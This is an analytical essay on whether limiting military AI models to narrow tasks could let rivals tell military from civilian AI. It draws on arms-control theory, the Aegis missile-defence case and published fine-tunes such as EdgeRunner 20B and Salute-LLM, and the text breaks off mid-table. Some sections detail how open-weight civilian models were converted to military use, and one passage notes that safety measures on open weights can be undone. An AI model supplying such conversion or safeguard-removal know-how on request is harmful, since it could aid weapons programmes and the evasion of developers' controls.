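# Can narrow, specialised models separate military AI from civilian AI?

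## What it would mean to tell a military model from a civilian one

Armed forces and civilian businesses now use many of the same artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of these are foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data for use in many different tasks. A foundation model that helps a shipping company plan its routes can also help an army plan its supply lines, which makes it a dual-use technology. Some writers on arms control have suggested that if armed forces built models for narrow tasks and did without general-purpose systems, an outsider might be able to tell military AI from civilian AI by what each model can do.

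### Why a state would want the line

The oldest reason is to read a rival's intentions. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), explains that because no authority stands above states to enforce agreements between them, many of the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, whether or not it means them harm. This is the security dilemma. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that strong could also raid another country's coast and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them, and often overlooked that their own fleet already threatened German trade and colonies. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later essay on Jervis's article, treats the dilemma as the key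 to how states with compatible goals still end up in competition and at war.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when the arms that protect a state differ from those it would need to attack. Peaceful states can then recognise one another, and they get some warning of aggression because an aggressor must first build and field offensive weapons. He extended the reasoning to civilian goods. A state can only want transport links with no commercial value for military reasons, so building them alarms its neighbours more than building a busy trade route would. This inference fails for foundation models. Almost every state has a commercial reason to want one, so a rival can conclude little from a state having one.

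*The GPT Dilemma* (2024), a paper Alan Hickey wrote at OpenAI, argues that a state has to know whether a rival's capability is military at all before it can ask whether that capability is offensive or defensive.

Diplomats between the world wars already doubted that anyone could draw this kind of line. Jervis recalls that the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that practical people could see that many cases fell clearly on one side or the other, even without a fine line between them. Simon's standard seems fairer for AI too, because a line that sorted most models correctly could be worth having even if a few didn't fit clearly on either side.

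A usable line between military and civilian models would also let states limit weapons without limiting their economies. Jervis observed that when offensive weapons can be distinguished from everything else, peaceful states can agree to ban them. Otherwise, a ban will either restrict civilian technology or miss some weapons. For example, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, so a ban on anti-satellite weapons has to address repair craft.

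Governments that control exports face the same difficulty. American policymakers have limited sales of advanced chips to China to slow the spread of the most capable models. Hickey calls the regulation of computing power "a coarse tool", because it will often hold back both civilian and military capacity. An exporter who could tell the two kinds of model apart could sell civilian models and withhold military ones.

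### How a model is made

Whether a line between military and civilian models can exist depends partly on what a model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes today's general-purpose models as neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm feeds examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand, and researchers still understand the inner workings poorly, so they mostly find out what a model can do by testing it. Once training ends, the weights make up the model. They fit in a fairly small file, and Hickey points out that someone could transfer or steal it without being easily detected.

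Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers call the calculation this requires "compute". The result is a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

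Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a much smaller set of chosen data. Developers use it to make a model more useful in general, or better in one field. In Hickey's military example, a model that can recognise objects after pretraining might, after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data, pick out the movements of an adversary's missiles. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of stronger models, a method that works only if a stronger model already exists.

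Developers then build the model into a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. An army might connect a model to its sensors, its command network or a weapon. Deployment, the last step, puts the system into use. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, which allows it to watch for misuse and refuse service. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download and change the resulting open-weight model, and the company cannot recall it.

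An outsider can observe different things at each stage of a model's development. Pretraining needs an industrial site that uses a lot of power and must shed heat, and a commentary in War on the Rocks, an online publication on security affairs, lists these among the promising features to monitor. The same commentary warns that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Fine-tuning leaves much less to see from outside. But Hickey argues that an inspector with access to the fine-tuning data would learn more about the owner's purposes from it than from the pretraining data, which is vast and mostly general. He rates military hardware as the easiest part to recognise.

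### General, specialised and narrow models

A "medical model" or a "military model" can often do a great deal outside its field, although the name implies that it can't. The argument about narrowness depends on this difference between what a model is called and what it can do.

A general model does many unrelated tasks. For example, a single model behind ChatGPT can help someone plan a holiday, explain a tax form and correct a computer program.

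A specialised model has had extra training for a single field, and it may keep all its general abilities. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes models built by giving Gemma 3, a family of general open-weight models, added training on chest X-rays, tissue slides, photographs of skin and retina, and medical exam questions. This training greatly improved their performance in medicine. The smaller MedGemma model graded diabetic eye disease correctly in 64.9% of retinal photographs, compared with 14.4% for the Gemma 3 model of the same size. It lost little in other fields. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, it scored 39.1% against Gemma's 43.6%, and on a multilingual test of general knowledge it scored a point higher. The larger MedGemma model lost more on MMLU-Pro, scoring 60.2% against Gemma's 67.5%.

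The developers deliberately preserved the model's older abilities. When they continued the smaller model's pretraining, they gave medical images a weight of only 10% and used Gemma's original kind of data for the rest. They also remark that many medical models do badly on tasks outside medicine. Specialisation can therefore reduce a model's breadth, but developers who want to keep that breadth have ways to do so. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor, also based on Gemma 3, that can interpret three-dimensional scans as well. The successor improved on most of the older medical tests but did worse on others, for instance falling from 73.4% to 67.6% on questions about biomedical research abstracts.

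A narrow model, such as speech-to-text software, can do only one task or a small family of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold of training compute above which a model is presumed to be general-purpose. According to the law firm Freshfields, they exclude models for transcribing speech or sharpening images even above that threshold, because such models lack generality. They treat the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality. Hickey's example of a narrow model is the AI in self-driving cars, which has knowledge of only one domain, and this limits the harm anyone could do with it.

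The boundary between narrow and general-purpose models is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose, although many people would consider it narrow. The report's reason is that scientists can adapt models of this type to other work, such as designing new peptides.

### Distinguishability and integration

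Two terms from the study of arms control describe how hard a dual-use technology is to police. Hickey takes both from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. They have since proposed that states agree to mark military AI, and they contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian use. Warships are highly distinguishable, since anyone who sees a battleship clearly can tell it from a freighter. Uranium enrichment is much less so, because the same plant can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and finding out which requires a close look inside.

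Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Small drones score high because armies use them to scout and strike, while farmers, surveyors and film crews use much the same machines. Nuclear technology scores low because, though important, it does only a few jobs at a limited number of sites, mostly isolated from other activities.

Integration matters because inspecting a highly integrated technology can expose secrets unrelated to the inspection. An inspector at an enrichment plant learns about nuclear fuel but little about the rest of the country's forces. An inspector at a drone factory may also learn secrets about many other weapons and about commercial products. When low distinguishability is combined with high integration, a state needs to inspect its rival closely, but both have strong reasons to refuse inspection. Hickey considers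 foundation models highly integrated and, on the whole, hard to sort into military and civilian, though he adds that distinguishability varies a good deal between stages of development.

Narrowness might in principle help on both counts. If a model can do only one task, an observer who identifies that task knows most of what there is to know about the model's purpose. A narrow model is also used in fewer places, so inspecting it should expose less.

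### Two ways narrowness could draw the line

One way to tell military models from civilian ones is to restrict armed forces to models so narrow that they have no use in the civilian economy, such as a model that only recognises armoured vehicles from the air. A rival who found such a model would know its purpose, as with Jervis's transport link that carries no commercial traffic. Alan Hickey's proposal to limit how general military models are takes this approach. Armed forces would lose the flexibility of general models. The restriction would fail if they kept the narrow models for show and secretly used a civilian general model as well.

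The other way is to restrict civilian models so that they cannot do military work. Developers could leave certain material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or put filters around it. These restrictions would also hurt developers and their customers, because much of what an army wants from a model is useful to everyone. Hickey mentions strategic awareness and long-term planning, which would help a business as well as an army. The separation fails if somebody restores the missing ability. Open-weight models are the most vulnerable, because users can alter the weights to undo safety measures added late in training.

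A rival would also have to check different models under each arrangement. For the first, it would need access to another state's military models, which are among the things that state least wants to show. For the second, it would need to check commercial models, many of which anyone can already test. A state could adopt both arrangements, but achieving one would not achieve the other. For example, an army's use of a narrow model for spotting vehicles does not make any civilian model less capable.

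### Three tests

Each case that follows faces the same three tests: separation, visibility and durability.

Separation means that a model can do military work or civilian work, but not both. Establishing this requires trying a military model on civilian tasks, or a civilian model on military ones, and measuring how well it does, because its name and training history are not enough to go on. Even a narrow model can do both kinds of work. A transcription model, for example, has only one skill, but it will transcribe an intercepted radio call as readily as a doctor's dictation.

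Visibility means that an outsider can check the separation without relying on the owner's word. A rival needs evidence from the training data, the weights, the model's behaviour under test or the hardware around it. That evidence must also concern the model in actual use, because an owner can show inspectors one set of weights and run another.

Durability means that the separation is hard to undo. The measure is the time, money, data and compute that someone would need to turn a civilian model to military use, or the reverse. The two stages of training give a rough scale. If conversion took a new pretraining run, few organisations could manage it, and those that could would need months at a site that rivals might notice. If it took only a thousand examples and some fine-tuning, it could be finished before anyone outside knew. Delay is also valuable because, as Jervis argued, a state that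 can count on warning can safely keep fewer arms. Hickey's account of conversion also includes work outside the model, such as testing it for military use and fitting it to existing defence systems, and this work may remain substantial even where the weights are easy to change.

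## Alan Hickey's proposal to limit how general military models are

Lawfare's author page for Alan Hickey lists him as a research scientist on OpenAI's geopolitics team. He proposed narrower military models in July 2024, in one paragraph of *The GPT Dilemma*. Most of the paper explains why foundation models make a rival's intentions hard to read, and the case for narrower models rests on that explanation.

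### From cheap conversion to hidden intentions

The "GPT" in the title stands for general-purpose technology, a technology that improves many kinds of work, as electricity does. Hickey expects governments to want foundation models throughout their economies because they raise productivity. The same models will also strengthen armed forces. His precedent is the electrification of warships, which made them faster, improved their communications and helped them avoid detection.

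Foundation models are easier to convert from one kind of work to another than older AI. An army could use a company's customer-support model to analyse intelligence, or a hospital's diagnostic model to sort the wounded on a battlefield. The easier this conversion is, the less a rival learns from seeing a state train or buy a model. When conversion is easy and quick, a rival may mistake a civilian programme for a military one and respond with a military programme of its own.

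If generality makes conversion easy, less general military models should make it harder. Hickey therefore suggests that states could limit how general certain models are. Models with "highly specialized functions" might be distinguishable by their narrow scope, and if they clearly differed from the models used in the economy, outsiders could tell the two apart.

Hickey cites as a precedent the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The treaty covered a narrow class of weapons, and each side was confident that it could recognise the other's missiles, partly through on-site inspections. But range is a physical quantity measured in kilometres, while there is no agreed unit for how general a model is, so negotiators would first have to decide what they were limiting.

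Hickey's proposal needs narrow models, but a specialized model isn't necessarily narrow. A general model fine-tuned for military work could keep most of its civilian abilities, much as MedGemma kept most of its general abilities after being fine-tuned for medicine.

### Where an outsider could tell the difference

Hickey divides the making and use of a model into four factors: inputs, model capabilities, the system around the model, and deployment. For each factor, he rates how easily an outsider could tell military AI from civilian AI. The ratings are his own judgements, not experimental results.

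| Factor | Component | Hickey's rating of distinguishability | His reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data | Low | Pretraining data is broad, and a small set of fine-tuning data can change a model's abilities cheaply |
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low | Developers keep the details secret, and the weights fit in small files |
| Inputs | Compute | Low to medium | The same chips serve phones, games, finance and armies, but large training sites and chip-making machines are traceable |
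| Model | Generality | Falls as models become more general | Skills such as long-term planning help businesses and armies alike |
| Model | Knowledge of a field | Falls as models improve in sensitive fields | In biology, for example, necessary research can look like dangerous work |
| Model | Uncertainty about abilities | Falls as uncertainty grows | Progress in a given field is hard to predict, and armed forces test in secret |
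| System | Hardware | High | Weapons do few tasks, cost a lot to repurpose, and show their purpose in tests and deployments |
| System | Software | Medium | The same application can serve both sides, though companies can watch for misuse |
| System | Information environment | Medium | Models make it cheaper to fake evidence and also cheaper to analyse it |
| Deployment | Specialisation | Rises as military and civilian deployments diverge | Drones, for example, already use different models from office assistants |
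| Deployment | Spillover | Falls as civilian gains carry over to the military | A better civilian model then makes a rival stronger |

Only hardware, which is not part of the model, gets a high rating. Hickey gives five of the eleven components a direction but no level, because their levels depend on what developers and armies do next. His proposal for narrower models aims to push two of these five, generality and specialisation, in the opposite direction from where he expects developers to take them.

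In rating compute, Hickey considers both the supply of advanced chips and the kinds of chips armies are likely to use. Governments could track the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips, because only the Dutch firm ASML makes them and it has few customers. But armies often care more about durable and secure chips than fast ones, and Hickey expects their foundation models to run mostly on older designs. A rival that tracked only the newest chips could therefore miss much of the military use. It would also struggle to recognise intelligence processing and weapons research, which can use ordinary commercial chips.

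### The Aegis example

Hickey illustrates the value of narrowness with Aegis, a US Navy missile-defence system that combines radars, computers and interceptor missiles. He says it uses traditional machine learning and can handle short- and medium-range missiles, but would do badly at other tasks, such as stopping long-range missiles or attacking. The United States could therefore deploy it to show concern about Iran without threatening Russia. Hickey says this is why Vladimir Putin supported an Aegis deployment in the Black Sea in 2009. A foundation model might generalise from medium-range to long-range missiles, and then deploying it would no longer reassure Russia.

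The history only partly supports Hickey. In the news report he cites, the Los Angeles Times' *Russia’s Putin praises Obama’s missile defense decision*, Putin welcomed the cancellation of a radar station in the Czech Republic and interceptors in Poland. RIA Novosti (2009) reported that the first Aegis ships would go to the Mediterranean and the North Sea. It is still plausible that Moscow preferred the new plan because its interceptors were less capable, but Putin's praise is weak evidence that he trusted a narrow AI system.

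The limit also seems to have come mainly from the missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Technical Basis for Russian Concern over NATO Missile Defense* (2011) lists a top speed of 3.3 km per second for the first version of the Standard Missile-3 (SM-3) interceptor and 4.5 to 5.5 km per second for the planned later versions. It was the faster versions that worried Russian officials. Lockheed Martin's *Artificial Intelligence and Aegis* (2023), Hickey's source on the software, describes AI that finds patterns in radar data and helps operators decide faster. A more general model in that role would not make the interceptor fly faster, and Hickey accepts that longer-range work would probably require new hardware.

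The system's narrowness did not last as a signal. In 2009, American officials were already telling reporters that later technology would let the system counter longer-range weapons. According to a White House fact sheet, the plan's fourth phase, due around 2020, was meant to help counter a possible future threat from intercontinental missiles. Russia asked for a binding promise that the system would never threaten Russia's deterrent. Ellen Tauscher, the US under secretary of state for arms control, replied, "I cannot give them assurances that look like limitations," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Sankaran's *Missile Defense Against Iran Without Threatening Russia* describes how the dispute stalled further cuts in nuclear weapons.

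The United States cancelled the fourth phase in March 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *The European Phased Adaptive Approach at a Glance*. But in November 2020 an Aegis destroyer used an interceptor from the third phase to destroy a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile. The White House had presented that phase as a defence against shorter-range missiles. Panda (2020), in *A New U.S. Missile Defense Test May Have Increased the Risk*, says Congress had ordered the test after North Korea flew intercontinental missiles in 2017. He cautions that the conditions were easy, because the target flew a shorter distance than a real North Korean missile would and probably carried no decoys, but Russia and China would still plan for the worst.

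Engineers had adapted Aegis to a new task even before Putin's remarks. In February 2008 the Navy used it to shoot down a failing American satellite, a colder, higher and faster target than any missile it had intercepted. Antonelli's *Satellite Shootdown* recounts that Lockheed Martin's engineers rewrote "hundreds of lines" of code while Raytheon's modified the missiles, and that the Navy returned its ships to normal within weeks. A Federation of American Scientists analysis attributed the whole change to software, but the Missile Defense Agency's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense* also mentions three modified missiles. The system's narrowness did fairly poorly on the test of durability, because a well-equipped team could extend it to a related task and then undo the change.

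The 2020 test also casts some doubt on the high rating for hardware. The Aegis interceptor sits in the Mark 41, a launcher that also holds air-defence and land-attack missiles. Panda reports that the manufacturer has delivered at least 11,000 of the launcher's cells, some to ten foreign navies. An observer can see that a ship with these cells is a warship, but cannot tell from the closed cells whether it is armed to defend or to attack.

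Aegis is also a purely military system, so it was already easy to tell apart from a civilian product. Its narrowness was useful because it gave Russia some idea of which country the United States was preparing for. The example supports the idea that limited abilities can reveal limited aims, but it doesn't show whether narrowness can separate military models from civilian ones.

### The conversion ratio

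Hickey uses a simple ratio to describe how much civilian progress helps an army. If models get x percent better at civilian work and this makes them y percent better at military work, the ratio is y/x. He reads a value near 1 as a sign of low distinguishability between military and civilian AI.

Two cases with invented numbers show how much the ratio can vary. In the low case, a new model is 40% better at office work but only 4% better at military tasks, because it is too unreliable for use in the field. The ratio is 4/40, or 0.1, and a rival can watch the company's progress without much alarm. In the high case, the same 40% improvement makes the model 36% better at military tasks. The ratio is 36/40, or 0.9, and almost every commercial advance is also a military one.

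In Hickey's account, the ratio can rise when testing and fitting a model for military use gets cheaper, because civilian gains then pass through more easily. It can also rise when companies build with the army in mind. Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip-maker, once received up to 95% of its revenue from the armed forces and NASA, while today's AI companies get theirs mainly from civilian customers.

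Hickey also uses the ratio as a guide to what outsiders can tell apart, but it measures spillover, and the two can differ. A better truck engine might improve army trucks as much as delivery trucks, giving a ratio close to 1, and an observer could still recognise an army truck by its armour and markings. A state might also train a secret military model that gains nothing from civilian progress. The ratio would then be close to 0, but that would not help a rival who could not find the model.

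The value also depends on the measure of gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model raises the share of correct answers from 80% to 88% on a civilian test and from 20% to 30% on a military one. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compares models on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. That scale and three more familiar measures give four different ratios for the same results.

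| Measure of improvement | Civilian gain (x) | Military gain (y) | y/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added to the score | 8 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Growth of the score | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Fall in the share of wrong answers | 40% | 12.5% | 0.31 |
| Points on the odds scale | 105 | 94 | 0.89 |

Someone could choose the third measure to play down the model's military value, or the second to raise alarm about it. The odds scale is perhaps the fairest because it treats progress near the top and bottom of a test the same way, but it does not settle which tests to use.

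The choice of which skills to compare can matter as much as the arithmetic. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat leading American models in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website or program that users see). The Decoder reported that the same model trailed them by a wide margin in tests of offensive hacking. A researcher who treated front-end coding as the civilian skill and hacking as the military one might conclude that little civilian ability carries over to military use. Testing long-term planning and document analysis instead could lead to a very different conclusion. CAISI's figure for Kimi K3's hacking ability is also uncertain, since it comes from a single set of 41 tasks.

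### What has changed since 2024

Hickey judged in 2024 that the ratio was low and that armed forces had made very limited use of foundation models. The judgement about use is now out of date. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had more than two million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, describes the platform's extension to versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Such wide use means the Pentagon has integrated these models much more deeply than it had when Hickey wrote. The ratio could still be low, however, because the number of users doesn't measure military strength and much of this use may be office work.

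He also wrote that all the companies producing frontier (the most advanced) models were American, and he took some comfort from this because their rules against misuse could keep the models out of certain military settings. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, now counts three American frontier developers against dozens of strong Chinese ones. Estimates of how far models lag behind the frontier vary. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, in April 2026 and found it eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The Decoder cites a British estimate of four to seven months for open models, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months.

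American companies may therefore still make the best models. But this lead offers little of the protection Hickey had in mind, since a model eight months behind today's best is far ahead of anything available in 2024. Chinese developers do not have to follow American companies' rules, and many of their models are open-weight, so an army can run them without anyone's permission.

Both changes make the problem Hickey identifies more pressing. They also make a limit on generality harder to negotiate, because more developers would have to follow it and armed forces have more to give up.

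### Limits on weapons platforms

Hickey doubts that states can limit models directly. He considers steering development so that foundation models become less versatile in military use than in the economy, but notes that developers are training increasingly general models. Given this trend, he finds limits on weapons platforms "a more viable solution". A weapons platform is the physical thing that carries or delivers a weapon, such as a missile, an aircraft or an armed drone.

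States could cap the number of such platforms, or agree not to combine foundation models with certain kinds of platform. They could also revise existing arms agreements to account for what AI adds to a weapon. Companies could still build and sell general models. The approach relies on the only component that Hickey gives a high rating. He expects it to be easier to verify, but he still sees serious difficulties in the current political climate.

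A cap on the number of missiles and aircraft is easier to check than a ban on putting foundation models into them, because inspectors can count the weapons. For the ban, they would have to check the software. Hickey acknowledges that it would be hard to confirm which model a weapon uses, because its owner can easily change the software.

Platform limits also don't cover most of what armies have been doing with foundation models. Hickey lists military planning, intelligence analysis, hacking and weapons research among the uses that states are exploring, and none of these requires a missile or aircraft that an inspector could count. He also names research as an area where civilian and military models are likely to be similar. Limits on platforms could therefore make some weapons less dangerous without making military models easier to tell apart from civilian ones.

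### Would a state accept narrower models?

An army that accepted narrow models might give up performance that its rival kept. Hickey describes foundation models as force multipliers, which make existing weapons and support services more effective. The gain comes largely from the models' breadth. A planner that understands supply, weather, politics and the enemy's habits is probably more useful than one that understands only supply. Graham quotes the Pentagon's top AI officer as saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The officer was responding to calls to slow AI development, but a commander would have the same reason to resist a limit on generality. Tauscher's government took this position when she refused to limit Aegis, even though the dispute was holding up nuclear arms control.

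The market also favours general models. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Defense One that some companies were offering armed forces commercial models already trained on commercial data, rather than models trained purely on military data. An army that wanted a separate narrow model might have to pay to develop it, while its rival bought a general one that millions of civilian customers had helped to fund.

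One answer is that a treaty would bind both sides, so neither would disarm alone. This works only if each side can check that the other has not kept a general model in reserve, and a model is much easier to hide than a fleet.

For some jobs, an army would lose little or nothing by using a narrow model. Hickey's example is the drone. It has to find its way through physical space and cannot always wait for a reply from a distant data centre. Its size and weight limit the computer it can carry, which limits the model it can run. A small model built for navigation may well do this job better than a large general one, in which case an army would choose it even without a treaty.

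Hickey notes that delay and weight matter much less in military planning and weapons development, and he leaves open whether civilian and military models will stay different there. Breadth is most valuable in these jobs, so a state would need strong evidence that a narrower model performed about as well before it agreed to use nothing else.

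## EdgeRunner 20B and Salute-LLM: military language models made from civilian ones

There is some evidence that a small military model can do as well as a large general one, but that model isn't narrow. In October 2025, EdgeRunner AI, which builds AI for soldiers to run on their own computers, presented EdgeRunner 20B, a fine-tuned version of an ordinary civilian model. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) reports that the model roughly matched GPT-5, one of the strongest general models at the time, on questions about military work. It also kept almost all of the civilian model's general abilities. Salute-LLM, which Korea University and the South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems made from a Chinese model in 2026, follows the same pattern.

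### How the company made EdgeRunner 20B

The company started from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with roughly 20 billion weights, few enough for it to run on a laptop. FitzGerald and colleagues say armies want such models because an enemy can destroy a data centre or cut the connection to it in wartime, and because security rules keep classified material off public networks even in peacetime.

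EdgeRunner 20B was fine-tuned on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document. A second used the summary and a passage from the document to write questions and answers. A third graded the results, repaired those with small faults and threw out the bad ones. This automation makes it cheaper to convert a civilian model, because the developer doesn't have to pay experts to write the training material.

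The training took some skill. The company did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs to find settings that added military knowledge without damaging the model's reasoning. One setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Of two otherwise similar runs, the one with a learning rate ten times higher produced more than four times as many errors on infantry questions.

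### The comparison with GPT-5

The company wrote four military tests. Both models can reason at low, medium or high effort before they answer, so the four tests gave twelve comparisons. Another language model graded the answers against reference answers.

| Test | Questions | Who wrote them | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | AI-assisted, checked by Army officers | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner better |
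| Combat medic | 446 | AI-assisted, checked by Army officers | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations | 142 | A former Army cyber expert | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | AI-assisted, checked by Army officers | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner better | EdgeRunner better |

EdgeRunner 20B therefore had three wins, two losses and seven ties. The company calls this parity, which is generous. A tie only means that the difference could be due to chance, and on a short test even a large difference could be. At medium effort, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on the cyber test, but this still counted as a tie because the test has only 142 questions. On the 5,000-question test, making about 5% fewer errors was enough for a win.

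The tests may also favour EdgeRunner. The company produced three of them with a version of the automated process that wrote the training records, so the model was trained on questions in a similar style. The company removed test questions that overlapped closely with the training records, but this wouldn't remove any advantage from the similar style. On the one test that a person wrote from scratch, EdgeRunner had no wins.

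Few people can check these results because the company keeps the tests hidden for national security reasons, though it invites US service members and civil servants to request an audit. The company also has a commercial interest in good results. FitzGerald and colleagues report no military test scores for the original gpt-oss-20b, so readers cannot tell how much of the performance came from the fine-tuning and how much from OpenAI's model.

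### What the military model can still do

The company's check for side effects is better evidence about narrowness than its comparison with GPT-5. The company ran EdgeRunner 20B and the original gpt-oss-20b on six public tests, covering school science, very hard science questions, school mathematics, following instructions, a range of academic subjects, and common misconceptions. It ran each test at three levels of reasoning effort, and the two models showed no significant difference in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

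The exception was school mathematics at low effort, where EdgeRunner made about 29% more errors. This difference may be due to chance. The company used the usual 5% significance threshold, so 18 comparisons between equally good models would be expected to produce about one false positive.

As with the military tests, these ties do not prove that the two models are equal. At high effort, for example, EdgeRunner made about 8% more errors on academic subjects but about 18% fewer on following instructions. The tests could miss small losses, but they would have shown if fine-tuning had made the model useless for civilian work. The same model could tell a soldier how artillery units fight back when the enemy is jamming their radios and help a child with a science assignment.

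The developers deliberately looked for settings that raised military performance with little loss elsewhere, and they say they want future models to do well on both military and general tests. They are also experimenting with pretraining on their own collection of military text and with models of a billion weights or fewer. Such a model might well turn out narrower, though the developers are not aiming for that.

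### How Salute-LLM compares with its civilian base

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison missing from the EdgeRunner paper by testing its model on military questions both before and after military training. Hanwha Systems provided 96% of the funding. The team started with Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has about 8 billion weights.

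They collected 8,119 public documents from the US Army, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and Pentagon. After removing duplicates and the worst 15% of the text, they had about 107 million tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model processes. They then continued pretraining the model on this text, mixed with about 10 million tokens of ordinary web pages.

In the second step, the team fine-tuned the model on 255,000 question-answer pairs, which taught it to use its new knowledge in answers. About a third of the pairs came from military doctrine, the official guidance on how forces should operate, and the rest from ten years of military news. In the last step, the team trained the model to prefer the better of two answers.

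The team made the military test's 2,638 open questions and 973 multiple-choice questions from passages kept out of the training data. The general score is an average over six public tests. The table compares Salute-LLM with Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's own finished version of the same base model, and with two larger general models.

| Model | Open military questions (0–100) | Multiple-choice military questions | General tests |
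|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2 | 77.3% | 63.5 |
| Salute-LLM | 64.5 | 86.0% | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.8 | 78.1% | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 92.2% | 82.4 |

Salute-LLM scored about nine points higher than Qwen3-8B on both kinds of military question and about one point higher on average on the general tests, so the military version was at least as general overall as the civilian one. Within the general tests, it did better on hard science questions (42.2 against 37.1) but worse at following instructions (71.0 against 76.3).

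Military training also raised Salute-LLM's scores on military questions above those of Qwen3-30B, which has almost four times as many weights. GPT-5, which had none of this training, still beat Salute-LLM by eight points on open questions and six on multiple choice. EdgeRunner 20B came closer to GPT-5, perhaps because it started from a larger model or because its developers used their own tests.

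The Salute test also has weaknesses. Its questions come from the same sources and automated process as the training questions, which should help Salute-LLM. GPT-5 chose which questions were good enough to keep, which may have helped GPT-5. But the main result was the same when two people with defence experience graded answers to 100 of the open questions. They ranked Salute-LLM first, Qwen3-30B second and Qwen3-8B third, as the automated grader had.

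Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of the model without the general examples. Its general score was 56.0, compared with 61.7 for the version that had them, and it scored 81.6% rather than 85.1% on multiple-choice military questions. Its shorter training may explain part of the difference. Still, the results suggest that even a developer who cares only about military performance has a reason to include general examples, and that a state that insisted on a narrow model could end up with one that is worse at military tasks.

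A third conversion had a similar outcome. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), a French entry in a competition to adapt language models, describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral for defence. The model improved on defence tasks, and its general performance stayed about the same or got better.

The Chinese military has reportedly done the same with an American model. The Japan Times (2024) carried a Reuters report that six Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT from Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers designed ChatBIT to process intelligence and inform operational decisions, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 records of military conversation, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model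 despite licensing restrictions*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* repeats a claim that it reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance, but the figure means little without details of the test. The reports describe a research project and do not show that Chinese forces use ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that such a ban is hard to enforce once the weights are public. The licence for Qwen3, a Chinese model, does not ban military use.

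### What it costs to convert a civilian model

Salute-LLM's developers published enough detail to estimate the cost of conversion. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) puts the pretraining data at about 36 trillion tokens. The military text that the South Korean team added came to 107 million:

107,000,000 ÷ 36,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000003, or 0.0003%

That is one token of military text for about every 336,000 tokens of original pretraining. If the original pretraining were a year of reading, the military text would add about a minute and a half.

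This figure leaves out the later stages, which took far more computing than the added pretraining. The table gives the team's own estimates. A chip-hour is one hour of running one chip, here an Nvidia B200, a high-end AI chip.

| Stage | Military material | General material | Passes through the data | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
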